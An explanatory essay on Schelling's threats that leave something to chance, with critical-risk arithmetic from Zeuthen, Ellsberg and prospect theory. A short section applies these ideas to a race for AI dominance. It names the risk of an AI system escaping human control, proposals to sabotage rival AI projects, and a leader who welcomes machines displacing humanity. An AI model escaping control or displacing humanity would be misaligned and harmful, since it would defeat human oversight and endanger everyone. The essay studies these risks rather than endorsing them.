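# Threats That Leave Something to Chance Against Adversaries Who Welcome Risk

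## What is a threat that leaves something to chance?

A threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to create a risk of disaster that the threatener does not fully control. In an ordinary threat, someone says he will choose to inflict harm if he doesn't get his way, whereas here the harm may happen whether he wants it to or not. The American economist Thomas Schelling named the idea and first stated it fully in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and he returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wanted to know how, in the Cold War, two countries that could ruin each other could still coerce each other.

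They might push to deter or to compel. Deterrence means keeping someone from starting something by making him expect to regret it. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means making someone act, for example by pulling back an army, or stop what he is already doing. Schelling uses two cars to explain why compellence is harder. A driver who parks across a road deters the next driver, who must now decide whether to crash. To make the first driver move, the second has to arrange things so that he will crash unless the first one moves, and few people would believe that he had.

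Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes on *credible commitments* define a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who complies. Deterrence needs some of both, because an adversary who expects punishment whatever he does has no reason to comply. Every threat therefore carries a tacit promise not to punish him if he does.

### Why nobody believes a threat of mutual suicide

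A threat is credible when the adversary believes the threatener would carry it out. But once a threat has failed to secure obedience, carrying it out gains the threatener nothing and will usually hurt him as well. One remedy is for him to commit himself beforehand so that he can't back out. Schelling's example is the American garrison in Western Europe, which Washington placed there as a "trip wire" so that a war in Europe would involve the United States whether or not the Russians thought Americans wanted to be involved.

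It is much harder for a state to commit itself to carrying out a threat when the punishment is nuclear war with another state, and each could absorb a first strike and still hit back. Pauly and McDermott describe the puzzle in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). A rational leader would never choose mutual annihilation, so a threat to choose it should not move anybody. Schelling had made the same point with two men in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him.

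Making the threat vague doesn't make it credible either. A leader who says only that he may retaliate admits that he may not, and that the decision is still his. His adversary will probably guess that, when the moment comes, he would rather not retaliate.

Schelling's solution was to make the uncertainty come from chance rather than from the threatener's decision. The man in the boat can start rocking it. He still doesn't want to drown, and the other man knows that, but the boat might now tip over even though neither of them wants it to.

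### The climbers and the chessboard

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagines two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff, one of whom wants to frighten the other. If the edge is clearly visible, the footing is firm, and neither climber ever gets dizzy, walking up to the edge frightens nobody, because each can stop exactly where he likes and neither will jump. If there are loose stones and gusts of wind, the same walk is alarming, because the climber could fall by accident and drag his partner down with him.

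This is why Schelling had already objected, in the earlier book, to the usual picture of the "brink" of war as a sharp edge where a statesman stands, looks down and decides. He describes a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery toward the chasm, and is so irregular that neither the person on it nor the people watching can say quite how great the danger is. Brinkmanship means moving down that slope step by step, raising the risk of a disaster that would harm both sides, to make the adversary give way first.

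Schelling uses a chess game in *Arms and Influence* to make the logic exact. He adds a fourth outcome to win, loss and draw, called disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. Disaster occurs as soon as one player has a knight across the centre line and the other has a queen across it.

Between competent players, this game never ends in disaster, because someone would have to make the fatal move knowingly, and nobody will. The rule still affects play, since a player who gets a knight across the line first keeps the other's queen from crossing. Deterrence therefore works perfectly, but compellence doesn't work at all. Once Black's queen is over the line, White cannot drive it back by threatening to bring a knight across, because Black knows that the move would be disastrous for White too.

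Then Schelling changes the rule. When a queen and an opposing knight are both across, the referee rolls a die. If it lands on one, both players suffer disaster. Otherwise play continues, and the referee rolls again if both pieces are still across after the next move.

White can now bring the knight over after the queen has crossed, accepting a one-in-six chance of disaster. Black must then either retreat or sit through another roll. If neither player retreats, the chance that disaster has struck rises from about 17 percent after one roll to 31 percent after two, 42 percent after three, and more than half after four. Each player only declines, for one more turn, to move his piece back, without ever threatening suicide. The outcome depends on how much danger each will tolerate before he retreats. Scholars of nuclear crises call this willingness to run risk in a particular dispute "resolve,"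 and in their account the less resolved side quits.

### Why the die makes the threat usable

The die cuts an indivisible threat into pieces small enough to use. All-out war comes in one size, too large for anyone to inflict on purpose over a limited quarrel, whereas a one-in-six chance of it, or one in a hundred, is something that a leader might bring himself to impose. Schelling compares it to a steady fine. Subjecting both sides to a 1 percent risk of enormous disaster for every week of defiance is something like charging both of them 1 percent of that disaster each week. (At that rate the cumulative risk is close to 10 percent after ten weeks and about 41 percent after a year, so it is a fine that nobody would want to pay for long.)

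Threats that leave something to chance are needed more for compellence than for deterrence. A deterrent threat is carried out only if the adversary misbehaves, so an excessive one may be wasteful but does no harm in itself. A compellent threat usually has to start hurting at once and keep hurting until the adversary complies. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who can speed up and refuse to slow down until the gun goes out of the window. Only the speeding will convince the hitchhiker, but both of them might die before he understands and obeys, so the driver has to choose a speed whose risk he can tolerate for that long. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, no speed would put pressure on the hitchhiker without causing a crash.

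Schelling's ideal instrument is a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with odds that the Russians know, and on the wrong number the box sets off total war. It runs until the Russians comply, and its owner cannot switch it off, so he never has to claim that he would decide on war. The more automatic the box, the less the Russians gain by waiting to see whether he will lose his nerve. Few real devices come close to this, and Schelling concedes in a footnote that someone who starts a danger he could also stop hasn't necessarily won anything, because the other side can sit tight and hope that he stops it. But he has turned a quarrel that he would have lost by default into a contest of nerves.

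A threat of risk also remains credible after an adversary defies it. If a government threatens certain war and the adversary goes ahead without war following, the government has shown that it was bluffing. If it had threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, peace would be the likely outcome even if the threat were real, so peace wouldn't show that the government was bluffing. This matters most when the government has misread the adversary, or when the adversary can't stop because he has lost control of his allies or commanders. In those cases, a threat of certain war leads to either war or humiliation.

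In *Arms and Influence* Schelling calls the risk "part of the price of intimidation", because the die rolls for both players. A government cannot create this risk just by announcing that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone, itself included, a little less sure that the situation will stay under control. The adversary has nothing to fear from a move that carries no danger, and the threatener shares whatever danger there is. In the first chess game a perfectly effective threat never needs carrying out, but players who use the die well will still sometimes blow themselves up.

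### Where the chance comes from

In practice, a threat of this kind depends on real sources of accident rather than a deliberate randomizing device. Schelling listed false alarms, mechanical failure, somebody's panic, madness or mischief, and misreadings of the enemy's intentions. He thought all of these become more likely as tension rises and forces go on alert. If so, a mild deterrent exists even if nobody designed it, because an aggressor knows that starting a crisis raises the risk of a war nobody chose.

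Fighting a small war raises the risk further. Schelling thought this was much of the purpose of Western troops in Europe. He pictured a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, rather than a single wire that either works or fails. The daily probability of detonation would rise as the enemy moved from wire to wire. On this view, a local war can be worth threatening even if one expects to lose it. President Kennedy reasoned similarly during the 1961 Berlin crisis. In a letter quoted by Pauly and McDermott, he told NATO's supreme commander that the Soviets had to see the alliance ready to fight at a lower level of violence and so "realize the great risks of escalation to nuclear war". Evidence that such risks actually influenced the Soviets is much thinner. Schelling credits the danger itself for the success of the 1958 American landing in Lebanon, but he offers this as his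 opinion and cites no evidence from the Soviet side.

Pauly and McDermott sort the sources of chance into three groups, mainly by who still controls the decision. The first group is accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because that was standard procedure during the alert. Leaders can make such accidents more likely by raising alert levels, moving forces closer to the enemy, or letting pilots buzz the other side's aircraft.

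The second source is the leader's limited self-control. He still makes the decision, but he may make it out of panic, rage or wounded pride, or because he is wrong about what the enemy is doing. Pauly and McDermott draw on psychological research into revenge and anger. Angry people take more risks and are more likely to expect to win, while frightened people do the reverse.

The third is control of others. A commander with authority to fire may use it, an ally may act without restraint, or the enemy may decide that a limited attack has crossed a line the attacker didn't know about. Their most instructive case is from 1757, when the French general Montcalm, besieging the British at Fort William Henry, warned the defenders that once his cannon opened fire he might be unable to restrain his indigenous allies. The British held out for another week and then surrendered on a promise of safe passage.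 The allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. The danger from Schelling's black box is supposed to end when the other side complies, but Montcalm's threat, though real, created a danger he couldn't end when the British did.

### Can a leader who keeps the final choice leave anything to chance?

Except in the third group, someone on the threatener's side still has to decide. Even an accidental nuclear explosion would not become a nuclear war unless a leader chose to respond. Robert Powell, a political scientist who built formal models of deterrence, made this objection to Schelling in 1985. If both sides' forces can survive an attack, striking first saves nobody. Each escalation is then deliberate, and a rational leader will always stop before the last one, so limited exchanges stay limited. For the risk to be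 real, someone has to act irrationally at the end of the sequence. If that is implausible then, in Powell's words, "there is nothing to be left to chance".

Pauly and McDermott agree that leaders keep the choice but reject the conclusion, because a choice can itself be uncertain. The adversary cannot know what a humiliated or frightened leader will do with an hour to decide, and the leader may not know either. Pauly and McDermott therefore picture the cliff with ledges instead of a smooth slope. A climber who slips lands hurt on the next ledge down, still able to think, and then climbs back up or perhaps jumps.

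Powell's argument is valid, but it needs a strong premise, namely that each side is confident the other's leader will still be calculating correctly after the first bombs have fallen. Without that confidence, some risk returns even if both leaders are sane. So Pauly and McDermott seem to be right on the narrow question. They are less fair to Schelling, whom they accuse of discounting human beings. The last pages of his chapter discuss how decisions depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies are finished, and the intellectual and emotional limits of officials under strain, and their own table credits him with recognizing panic, madness and misapprehension.

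A disagreement remains over whether such a threat can rest on uncertainty about the leader making it. Schelling thought that keeping an enemy guessing made sense only if he was guessing about events, and that inviting him to guess about one's motives looked like a bluff. Pauly and McDermott place much of the uncertainty back inside the leader, where it is hard to display and easy to fake. Their example is Richard Nixon's "madman" strategy. In October 1969 Nixon sent eighteen nuclear-armed B-52s toward Soviet airspace and had them turn away at the last minute, part of an effort to persuade Moscow and Hanoi that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. A senior North Vietnamese official later recalled that his side had seen through it, since American troops were going home and the big stick was getting smaller. The flights were dangerous (two of the bombers came unsafely close to each other),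 but the people Nixon wanted to frighten were judging him rather than the risk of an accident.

Pauly and McDermott illustrate their theory with historical cases but don't test it, and some of their own material weakens the case for the method they defend. They report that leaders tend to overrate their control over events and to see the other side as more unified and disciplined than it is. A leader who overrates his control will underrate the chance of an accident, and so fear a shared risk less than he should. If he also overrates the other side's discipline, he will read an accident as an order from the top, which makes the risk more dangerous. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who study nuclear coercion, doubt that leaders practice brinkmanship much at all. They write of a "brinkmanship myth", arguing that leaders in crises try to keep control. Pauly and McDermott reply, correctly,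 that a leader trying to keep control can still create risk, but this also makes deliberate brinkmanship harder to distinguish from bad luck.

### Why the idea has come back with AI

Advanced AI means systems that match or surpass skilled people across most intellectual work, including research on AI itself. It raises the fear of losing control, so that people can no longer direct or stop such a system, and the fear of AI dominance, a lead in AI large enough to let one state dictate terms to the others. Together these fears recreate the problem that Schelling started from. A nuclear power that fears a rival's lead can hardly make a credible threat to start a nuclear war over a data centre. But a system that escaped control would endanger the state that built it along with everyone else, so the race itself may generate a shared risk without anyone setting it up as a threat, much as Schelling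 thought Cold War crises did. Some strategists want to add a danger on purpose by threatening to sabotage a rival's project, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Either way, the pressure works only on a leader who would rather back down than let the danger grow, and a leader who wants AI dominance badly enough might not.

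## How much danger will a leader accept, and why do some accept more?

A leader under pressure from a shared risk can give way, with a roughly predictable result, or stand firm and either win or suffer the disaster. His critical risk is the highest probability of disaster at which he would still rather stand firm, and it follows from how he values those three outcomes.

Let W be the value he puts on winning, S the value of giving way, and D the value of disaster. If the probability of disaster is r, standing firm is worth (1 − r)W + rD to him on average. He stands firm as long as that average is at least S. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives his critical risk, r*:

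r* = (W − S)/(W − D)

The top of the fraction is the distance from winning to giving way, and the bottom is the distance from winning to disaster. The critical risk, r*, is how far giving way lies along the line from winning to disaster, as a share of the whole distance. The units don't matter, since doubling all three values, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change r*.

Suppose a leader values winning at 100, giving way at 0 and disaster at −900. His critical risk, the chance of disaster above which he gives way, is 100/1,000, or 10 percent. At a 5 percent risk, standing firm is worth 95 − 45 = 50 to him, so he stands firm. At 20 percent, it is worth 80 − 180 = −100, so he gives way.

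A second leader agrees with the first about the value of winning and of disaster, but he sees giving way as subjugation and values it at −800. His critical risk is 900/1,000, or 90 percent. At a 20 percent risk, standing firm is worth −100 to him too, but that is better than the −800 he assigns to giving way. He accepts more risk than the comfortable first leader because he is cornered, not because he is braver or madder.

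### From wage disputes to blackmail

In 1930, before nuclear weapons existed, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen used this calculation to explain how employers and unions settle on a wage. Suppose a union asks for 30 an hour, the employer offers 20, and workers would end up with 10 if talks collapsed. The union can accept 20 for certain or hold out and end up with either 30 or 10, so its critical risk is (30 − 20)/(30 − 10), or 50 percent. The employer does the same calculation. In Zeuthen's account, the side with the lower critical risk makes the next concession, and then both calculate again. John Harsanyi, who later won a Nobel prize for work on game theory, brought the idea to the attention of game theorists. *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956) discusses it alongside the bargaining theories of John Hicks and John Nash.

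Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objected that Zeuthen's bargainers behave "almost perversely" because at every round they ignore the concessions already made and compare holding out only with total capitulation. The objection carries over to leaders, because S in the formula is the value of only one way of giving way, and most disputes offer several. If the comfortable leader can get a compromise worth 50 to him, he has only 50 left to gain by standing firm, and his critical risk falls from 10 to 5 percent. If someone offers the cornered leader terms that he values at 0 instead of −800, his critical risk falls from 90 to 10 percent. A leader therefore has a separate critical risk for each demand he faces.

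The economist Daniel Ellsberg applied the calculation to threats in a series of public lectures in Boston in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), one of those lectures, reprinted by the RAND Corporation, treats blackmail and deterrence as the same activity. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish the victim.

Ellsberg's opening case was a bank robbery, which Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. A grey-haired woman passed a New York bank teller a note claiming that the glass on his ledge held acid and that she had two men in the bank. He gave her $3,420. Casselman puts the damage to the teller at 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 20 if he hands over the money, and 100 if he resists and she carries out the threat. The critical risk is then 20 percent, so the teller should pay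 even if he thinks she is probably bluffing, as long as he isn't more than 80 percent sure.

On this view, the threatener must raise the victim's estimate of the danger above the victim's critical risk. Ellsberg listed four ways to do it. She can bind herself irrevocably, put up something she will forfeit if she backs down, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for her to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg cited Hitler as someone who appeared irrational because he was. In all four cases the victim has to guess what the threatener will do. With Schelling's die, the victim knows the odds but still compares the danger with his critical risk.

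Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the term "critical risk" to surprise nuclear attack, where the gamble is reversed. A Soviet leader chooses whether to wait or strike. Waiting is the gamble, because either peace continues or the Americans strike first, and striking is the sure thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values continued peace at 100, striking first at 60 and being struck at −100. His critical risk is 40/200, so he will wait unless he thinks an American attack is more than 20 percent likely.

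Ellsberg then considered a proposal to station unprotected missiles in Europe. They would do great damage in an American first strike, but a Soviet first strike would destroy most of them on the ground. The missiles would therefore make being struck much worse for the Soviets while hardly changing the result they could expect from striking first. If the value of being struck drops from −100 to −300, the critical risk drops from 20 to 10 percent, and a false alarm need be only half as convincing to make a Soviet attack look sensible. Here everyone should hope for a high critical risk, because a leader who tolerates danger goes on waiting. Accepting risk makes a leader hard to deter only when the act to be deterred is the riskier choice.

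### Why survived risk doesn't count

The formula describes a single gamble that settles the dispute. With Schelling's die, each roll either brings disaster or leaves the dispute unresolved, so the cumulative chance of disaster rises from one in six after the first roll to 84 percent after ten.

Suppose first that a leader had to commit to all the rolls in advance, each with a 17 percent chance of disaster. The comfortable leader would refuse even one. A leader with a critical risk of 20 percent would accept one roll but not two, which carry a combined risk of 31 percent. The cornered leader would accept twelve, with a combined risk of 89 percent. With Schelling's slower device, which carries a 1 percent chance of disaster each week, the comfortable leader would accept ten weeks and the cornered leader more than four years.

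But leaders don't commit to a number of rolls in advance. Before any rolls, three of them amount to a 42 percent risk. Once a leader has survived all three, retreating can't undo the risk he took, and the fourth roll carries the same one-in-six chance of disaster as the first. His critical risk applies to each new roll, and past rolls don't use it up. A leader who would have refused two rolls at the outset may therefore sit through ten, if before each one he believes it will make the other side retreat. His choices are consistent, but by the tenth roll he has misjudged the other side nine times and escaped disaster each time by luck.

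Suppose a leader is considering one more roll, after which he will retreat if the other side hasn't. He gains W − S if the roll is harmless and the other side then retreats, and he loses S − D if the roll is disastrous. If p is the chance that the other side retreats after a harmless roll, the gamble is worth taking when 5/6 × p × (W − S) is at least 1/6 × (S − D). A leader with a critical risk of 20 percent has to be at least 80 percent sure that the other side will retreat, while the cornered leader needs only a 2 percent chance. He will therefore stay through many rolls without being optimistic, and the other side may mistake his staying for confidence.

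The tenth roll may differ from the first. Schelling expected the odds to worsen as tension rose, and a leader who would accept a 5 percent risk this week may refuse 15 percent next week. Yielding may also become worse for a leader who has spent ten weeks telling his country that he will never do it. The danger he has survived is past, but those speeches still count against him if he backs down. If S falls from 0 to −100 as a result, the comfortable leader's critical risk doubles to 20 percent.

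### Large stakes, and disasters that seem little worse than losing

The cornered leader has a high critical risk because he has a lot at stake. Both the prize, W, and the payoff from defeat, S, affect critical risk, but making defeat worse raises it more than an equal increase in the prize. W appears in both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the effect of raising it tails off. If the comfortable leader's prize grew from 100 to 1,000, his critical risk would be 53 percent, and the prize would have to reach 8,100 to bring it to 90 percent. S appears only in the top, so lowering it from 0 to −800 brings his critical risk to 90 percent with the prize still at 100.

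This suggests that a leader will usually accept more danger out of fear of a rival's victory than out of desire for his own. AI dominance involves both motives, because one leader may see it as an enormous prize while his rival sees it as subjugation. Each could have a high critical risk without any unusual appetite for danger, and either could see the other as the reckless one.

A leader can also accept more danger because disaster looks mild to him. If he still values winning at 100 and giving way at 0, but values disaster at −11 instead of −900, his critical risk is 100/111, again about 90 percent. He may already be losing a war and expect to be ruined either way, or he may think that shelters would save most of his people. With AI, he may not believe that a system nobody could stop would do much damage. His critical risk rises as the gap between giving way and disaster shrinks relative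 to the gap between winning and disaster. This happens when giving way looks worse to him, as it does to the cornered leader, or when disaster looks less bad.

*The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (Ellsberg 2024) describes an extreme case, in which officials recommend and choose policies as if only two values existed, 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. They have no category for stalemate, don't distinguish a small defeat from a huge one, and give no separate weight to the dangers of the policies themselves. In the formula, W is then 1 while S and D are both 0, so the critical risk is 100 percent. These officials would prefer any plan with some chance of victory to accepting defeat, however likely the plan is to end in something much worse than defeat.

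Ellsberg says only that officials acted "as if" a lost province and a destroyed country were equally bad. He claims that this pattern let him reliably foresee what advisers and decision-makers would do, whether or not it was rational. He doesn't claim that they would have agreed with the comparison if asked. That makes the pattern more worrying in one way, since an official with sensible values could still act on the two-valued scale because the only question anyone puts to him in a crisis is how to avoid losing.

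### Taste for gambles and fear of loss

Some leaders accept more danger because they like to gamble. Economists model this by changing how much each outcome is worth to the leader. Suppose disaster is worth 0, the status quo 50 and dominance 100, and giving way means settling for the status quo. A risk-neutral leader uses these values as they are, so his critical risk, the highest chance of disaster he will accept, is 50/100, or 50 percent. If a leader instead feels the square of each value, the outcomes are worth 0, 2,500 and 10,000 to him, and his critical risk is 7,500/10,000, or 75 percent. He sees the gain from the status quo to dominance as three times as large as the loss from the status quo to disaster. A cautious leader, who feels the square root of each value, has a critical risk of 29 percent.

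Movsisyan (2021), in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, notes that most formal theories of bargaining derive a leader's resolve to fight from costs and benefits, but routinely treat his attitude to risk as a fixed personal trait and don't explain it. This is a weakness if the trait largely determines how much danger he will accept.

A love of gambling can greatly raise the risk a leader will accept when the three outcomes are evenly spaced, as they are above, but it has much less effect when disaster is far worse than giving way. If we shift the comfortable leader's values so that disaster is 0, giving way is 900 and winning is 1,000. Squaring these values raises his critical risk from 10 percent to 19 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would take roughly the twenty-second power. On the evenly spaced scale, a leader with that curve would trade the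 status quo for a one-in-four-million chance of dominance, with disaster otherwise. A power curve is only one way to model a love of gambling, but any reasonable model has the same problem. If a leader with ordinary stakes seems ready to accept a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, a bold temperament probably isn't the explanation.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, gives a more specific account of temperament. They asked people to make choices about hypothetical money. Offered a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds or an 80 percent chance of 4,000, 80 percent of people took the certain money. When the same sums were losses, 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble costs more on average.

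Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually where they think they stand now. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People also become less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so losing a fourth thousand dollars hurts less than losing the first. This makes it tempting to risk a larger loss to escape a certain one.

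The risk a leader will accept depends on the point from which he measures gains and losses. In 1992 Kahneman and Tversky estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and that the felt value of either grows roughly as the 0.88 power of its size. On the evenly spaced scale, a leader who counts from the status quo sees dominance as a gain of 50 and disaster as a loss of 50. Because the loss weighs more, his critical risk is only 31 percent, lower than a risk-neutral leader's. If he counts from dominance, perhaps because his country has led for decades or because he has promised his public that it will, the status quo is already a loss of 50 and disaster is a loss of 100. His critical risk is then 54 percent. The outcomes are the same in both cases, but in the second he sees the status quo as losing a lead rather than failing to gain one.

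So a leader who thinks his lead is slipping may be harder to frighten than a rival who never had one. But Kahneman and Tversky also found that people give small probabilities too much weight, which should make a 1 percent chance of disaster unusually frightening. The theory has no rule for finding a leader's reference point, so an analyst who already knows what the leader did can always choose one that fits. The reference point also matters less when disaster is much worse than defeat. With the comfortable leader's values, and ignoring the extra weight on small probabilities, moving his reference point from giving way to winning raises his critical risk from about 6 percent to 13 percent.

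### Misjudged odds, and harm that falls on others

A leader can also stand firm because he underestimates the danger. This doesn't change W, S or D, so his critical risk stays the same. But he compares it with the risk he believes he is running, which may be far below the real one. If the comfortable leader thinks the danger is a fifth of what it is, he will stand firm until the real probability of disaster reaches 50 percent, and will think he is being prudent. Pauly and McDermott observe that leaders overrate their control over events, which makes this more than a theoretical possibility.

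The probabilities in Ellsberg's 1960 framework are the decision-maker's own expectations, and he warned that calculations based on them have limits. Washington might calculate that Moscow had every reason to hold back, but war could still come if the estimates were bad, the facts changed quickly, or Soviet behaviour was impulsive, badly coordinated, or the work of subordinates without authority. Because a critical risk is a threshold for a decision, it offers no protection against someone who acts without making that decision.

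W, S and D are the leader's own values, and he may not suffer what his country suffers. Suppose the comfortable leader's values fairly represent his country's interests, so that his country would want him to stop at 10 percent, but he has a deep bunker and disaster is only −400 for him personally. His critical risk rises to 100/500, or 20 percent. If he would also lose his office and perhaps his liberty by giving way, so that he personally puts it at −350, his critical risk rises to 450/500, or 90 percent. Most of the increase comes from his fear of losing office.

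In *Nuclear Hero's "Crime" Was Making Us Safer*, Ellsberg drew a similar lesson from his time in government and his later study of national security disasters. He came to believe that the most dangerous practices reflected the priorities of top officials, such as getting re-elected or avoiding condemnation for what they had already done. This is the judgment of a well-placed and very critical insider, and it doesn't measure how often private motives change a decision. But the arithmetic shows that an ordinary wish to stay in office is enough, if the leader weighs it against a disaster that he expects other people to suffer.

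### When disaster is the better outcome

All of these leaders, except Ellsberg's two-valued officials, would give something up to avoid disaster. A catastrophe-seeking leader wouldn't, because he prefers disaster to giving way, so D is higher than S in the formula. If winning is worth 100 to him, giving way 0 and disaster 50, r* is 200 percent. No probability can be that high, so even certain disaster wouldn't make him yield. If he prefers disaster even to winning, the denominator is negative and the formula no longer works. He would then want a threatener to raise the risk.

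The two-valued officials are on the border between fearing disaster and wanting it. They see no difference between defeat and disaster, so they would accept any risk short of certainty, but they don't want disaster to happen. The cornered leader is well short of that border. He dreads disaster more than anything else and will back down if it becomes likely enough. Only the catastrophe-seeker wants disaster, though a newspaper might describe all of them as willing to risk the end of the world.

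Real people who seek catastrophe are hard to classify too. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, taught that Armageddon was near and that its own followers would survive it. Someone who believes this wants what comes after the catastrophe, so the prospect of one that would also kill the faithful might deter him. The nearest equivalent with AI would be a leader who thought that machines that displaced humanity would be worthy successors. He wouldn't fear losing control of AI, but he might fear a malfunction that left no worthy successor.

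### What an observer can tell from behaviour

Suppose an intelligence service is watching six leaders. Each stands firm when the real probability of disaster is below about 90 percent and gives way when it is higher.

| Why he stands firm | W | S | D | What else is different about him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He sees giving way as subjugation | 100 | −800 | −900 | Nothing |
| He wants an enormous prize | 8,100 | 0 | −900 | Nothing |
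| He thinks disaster is little worse than losing | 100 | 0 | −11 | Nothing |
| He has a bunker and fears losing office | 100 | −350 | −400 | His country's own values are 100, 0 and −900 |
| He loves gambles | 100 | 0 | −900 | He feels the twenty-second power of each value, counted up from disaster |
| He misjudges the odds | 100 | 0 | −900 | He thinks the risk is a ninth of what it is |

The service could not tell the leaders apart from their decisions alone. The usual way of measuring values makes the problem worse. Ellsberg used the utilities introduced by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which are numbers chosen to reproduce a person's choices among gambles. The method sets winning at 100 and disaster at 0, then finds the risk of disaster at which a leader would find standing firm and giving way equally good. If that risk is 90 percent, giving way gets a utility of 10. The first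 five leaders therefore all have the same utilities of 100, 10 and 0. The sixth would seem to have them too if the service assumed that he knew the real odds. A leader's low utility for giving way cannot explain why he accepts a 90 percent risk, because it was calculated from his willingness to accept that risk.

A leader's behaviour rarely reveals the most danger he will accept, his critical risk, because leaders don't keep going until they reach their limit. Standing firm in one crisis shows only that his critical risk is at least as high as the danger he thought he was in. The observer has to estimate that danger, and then estimate the leader's own estimate of it. A player who sits through three rolls of Schelling's die, with a one in six chance of disaster on each, has survived what was a 42 percent risk at the outset. But he has shown only that he will accept one in six, since that is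 all he faced at any one decision. A historian who adds up the danger over a long crisis and assumes the leader was willing to run all of it will make him seem much more tolerant of risk than his behaviour has shown.

Other evidence can help show why a leader accepts danger. A leader who enjoys gambling should take risks in one dispute after another, even when little is at stake, whereas one who feels cornered should no longer feel that way once the demand changes. A leader who has misjudged the odds may change course when somebody he trusts gives him a better estimate, but a leader who already knew the odds would not. However, few leaders go through more than one or two grave crises, and no two crises have the same stakes. The observer's own estimates can also mislead him. If he thinks his demand is modest, he will set S near 0 for the other leader, and can then explain a refusal to yield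 only by temperament, error or madness.

A leader under threat also has reasons to mislead the threatener about how much risk he will accept. Ellsberg listed appearing irrational as one of four techniques for the threatener, but it also helps the leader, because people are reluctant to raise a shared risk against someone who might welcome it. A comfortable leader with a critical risk of 10 percent therefore gains by talking like a fanatic or a cornered leader, who may say the same things and mean them.

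## Does the threat lose its force when the adversary accepts more risk than you do?

The threat can lose all its force. Suppose a threatener's critical risk, the highest chance of disaster he will accept rather than give way, is 10 percent, his adversary's is 90 percent, and both know this. If the threatener starts to raise the danger, which is the same for both, he will reach his limit long before the adversary does, so the adversary only has to wait. The threatener can foresee this, so he does better to concede now than to risk disaster and concede afterwards.

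Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, derives the same result from a formal model. He defines a state's resolve as the maximum risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail, which is the same as its critical risk. In his model, when both states know which of them is more resolute, even if they don't know each other's exact limits, the less resolute one never escalates and no crisis occurs.

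Schelling noticed a version of the problem in his own chess game. If disaster is only somewhat worse than losing, he wrote, the losing side may have "more immunity to the other's threat". Suppose a player values winning at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −10, and must either retreat and lose or stay for another roll of the die, which has a one-in-six chance of bringing disaster. The expected loss from the roll is 10 × 1/6, or about 1.7, and the expected gain is at most 5/6, so he retreats even if he is sure that his opponent would back down after the roll. If disaster is only −1, the expected loss is 1/6, and he should stay if he thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that his opponent will back down. He is also then better placed than his opponent to make threats.

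All of this follows if the adversary tolerates more danger than you do in the dispute at hand and both sides know it, but often one of those conditions fails.

### Whose limit is higher depends on the quarrel

An adversary whose limit is a 90 percent risk will give way at 91 percent, but a threatener who can't bear more than 10 percent won't raise the danger that far. More importantly, a leader's limit, or critical risk, varies with the demand, so the bolder of two leaders may have the lower limit for some demands.

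In a hypothetical dispute, a reckless leader wants a neighbour's province. He values taking it at 100, going without it at 0 and disaster at only −100, so his critical risk is 50 percent. The neighbour is cautious, but losing the province would end his country's independence. He values keeping it at 0, losing it at −900 and disaster at −1,000. His critical risk is therefore 90 percent, so the reckless leader gives way first.

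Powell applies the same reasoning to small nuclear powers that Washington regards as rogues. He argues that such a regime will generally be willing to run greater risks to stay in power than the United States will run to depose it. He therefore expects nuclear weapons to protect these regimes from overthrow, whether or not their leaders are unusually bold. The same regime might be much easier to frighten if it were seeking something inessential from a neighbour.

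This reply to the pessimists works best for a state defending itself. It is less reassuring when a state is protecting an ally, because the protector usually cares less about the ally's territory than the ally does, and may care less than the attacker does.

### Bidding against a hidden limit

The threatener rarely knows how much risk his adversary will accept, so a threat can still work even if the threatener is cautious. Suppose he thinks he faces either the comfortable leader of the previous section, whose critical risk is 10 percent, or the cornered one, whose critical risk is 90 percent. He builds a black box like Schelling's that carries a total risk of disaster of 11 percent and stops only if the adversary complies. The comfortable leader would comply at once, while the cornered leader would accept the full risk, after which the threatener would concede.

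If the threatener values winning at 100, conceding at 0 and disaster at −900, the box is a good bet as long as he is at least 50 percent sure that he faces the comfortable leader. If he values disaster at −1,900 instead, his critical risk is only 5 percent, half the comfortable leader's, but the box is still a good bet if he is at least 68 percent sure. The threat can therefore be rational even when the threatener is the more cautious side. As the cornered leader becomes more likely, the threat stops being worth making well before the threatener is certain that he faces that leader.

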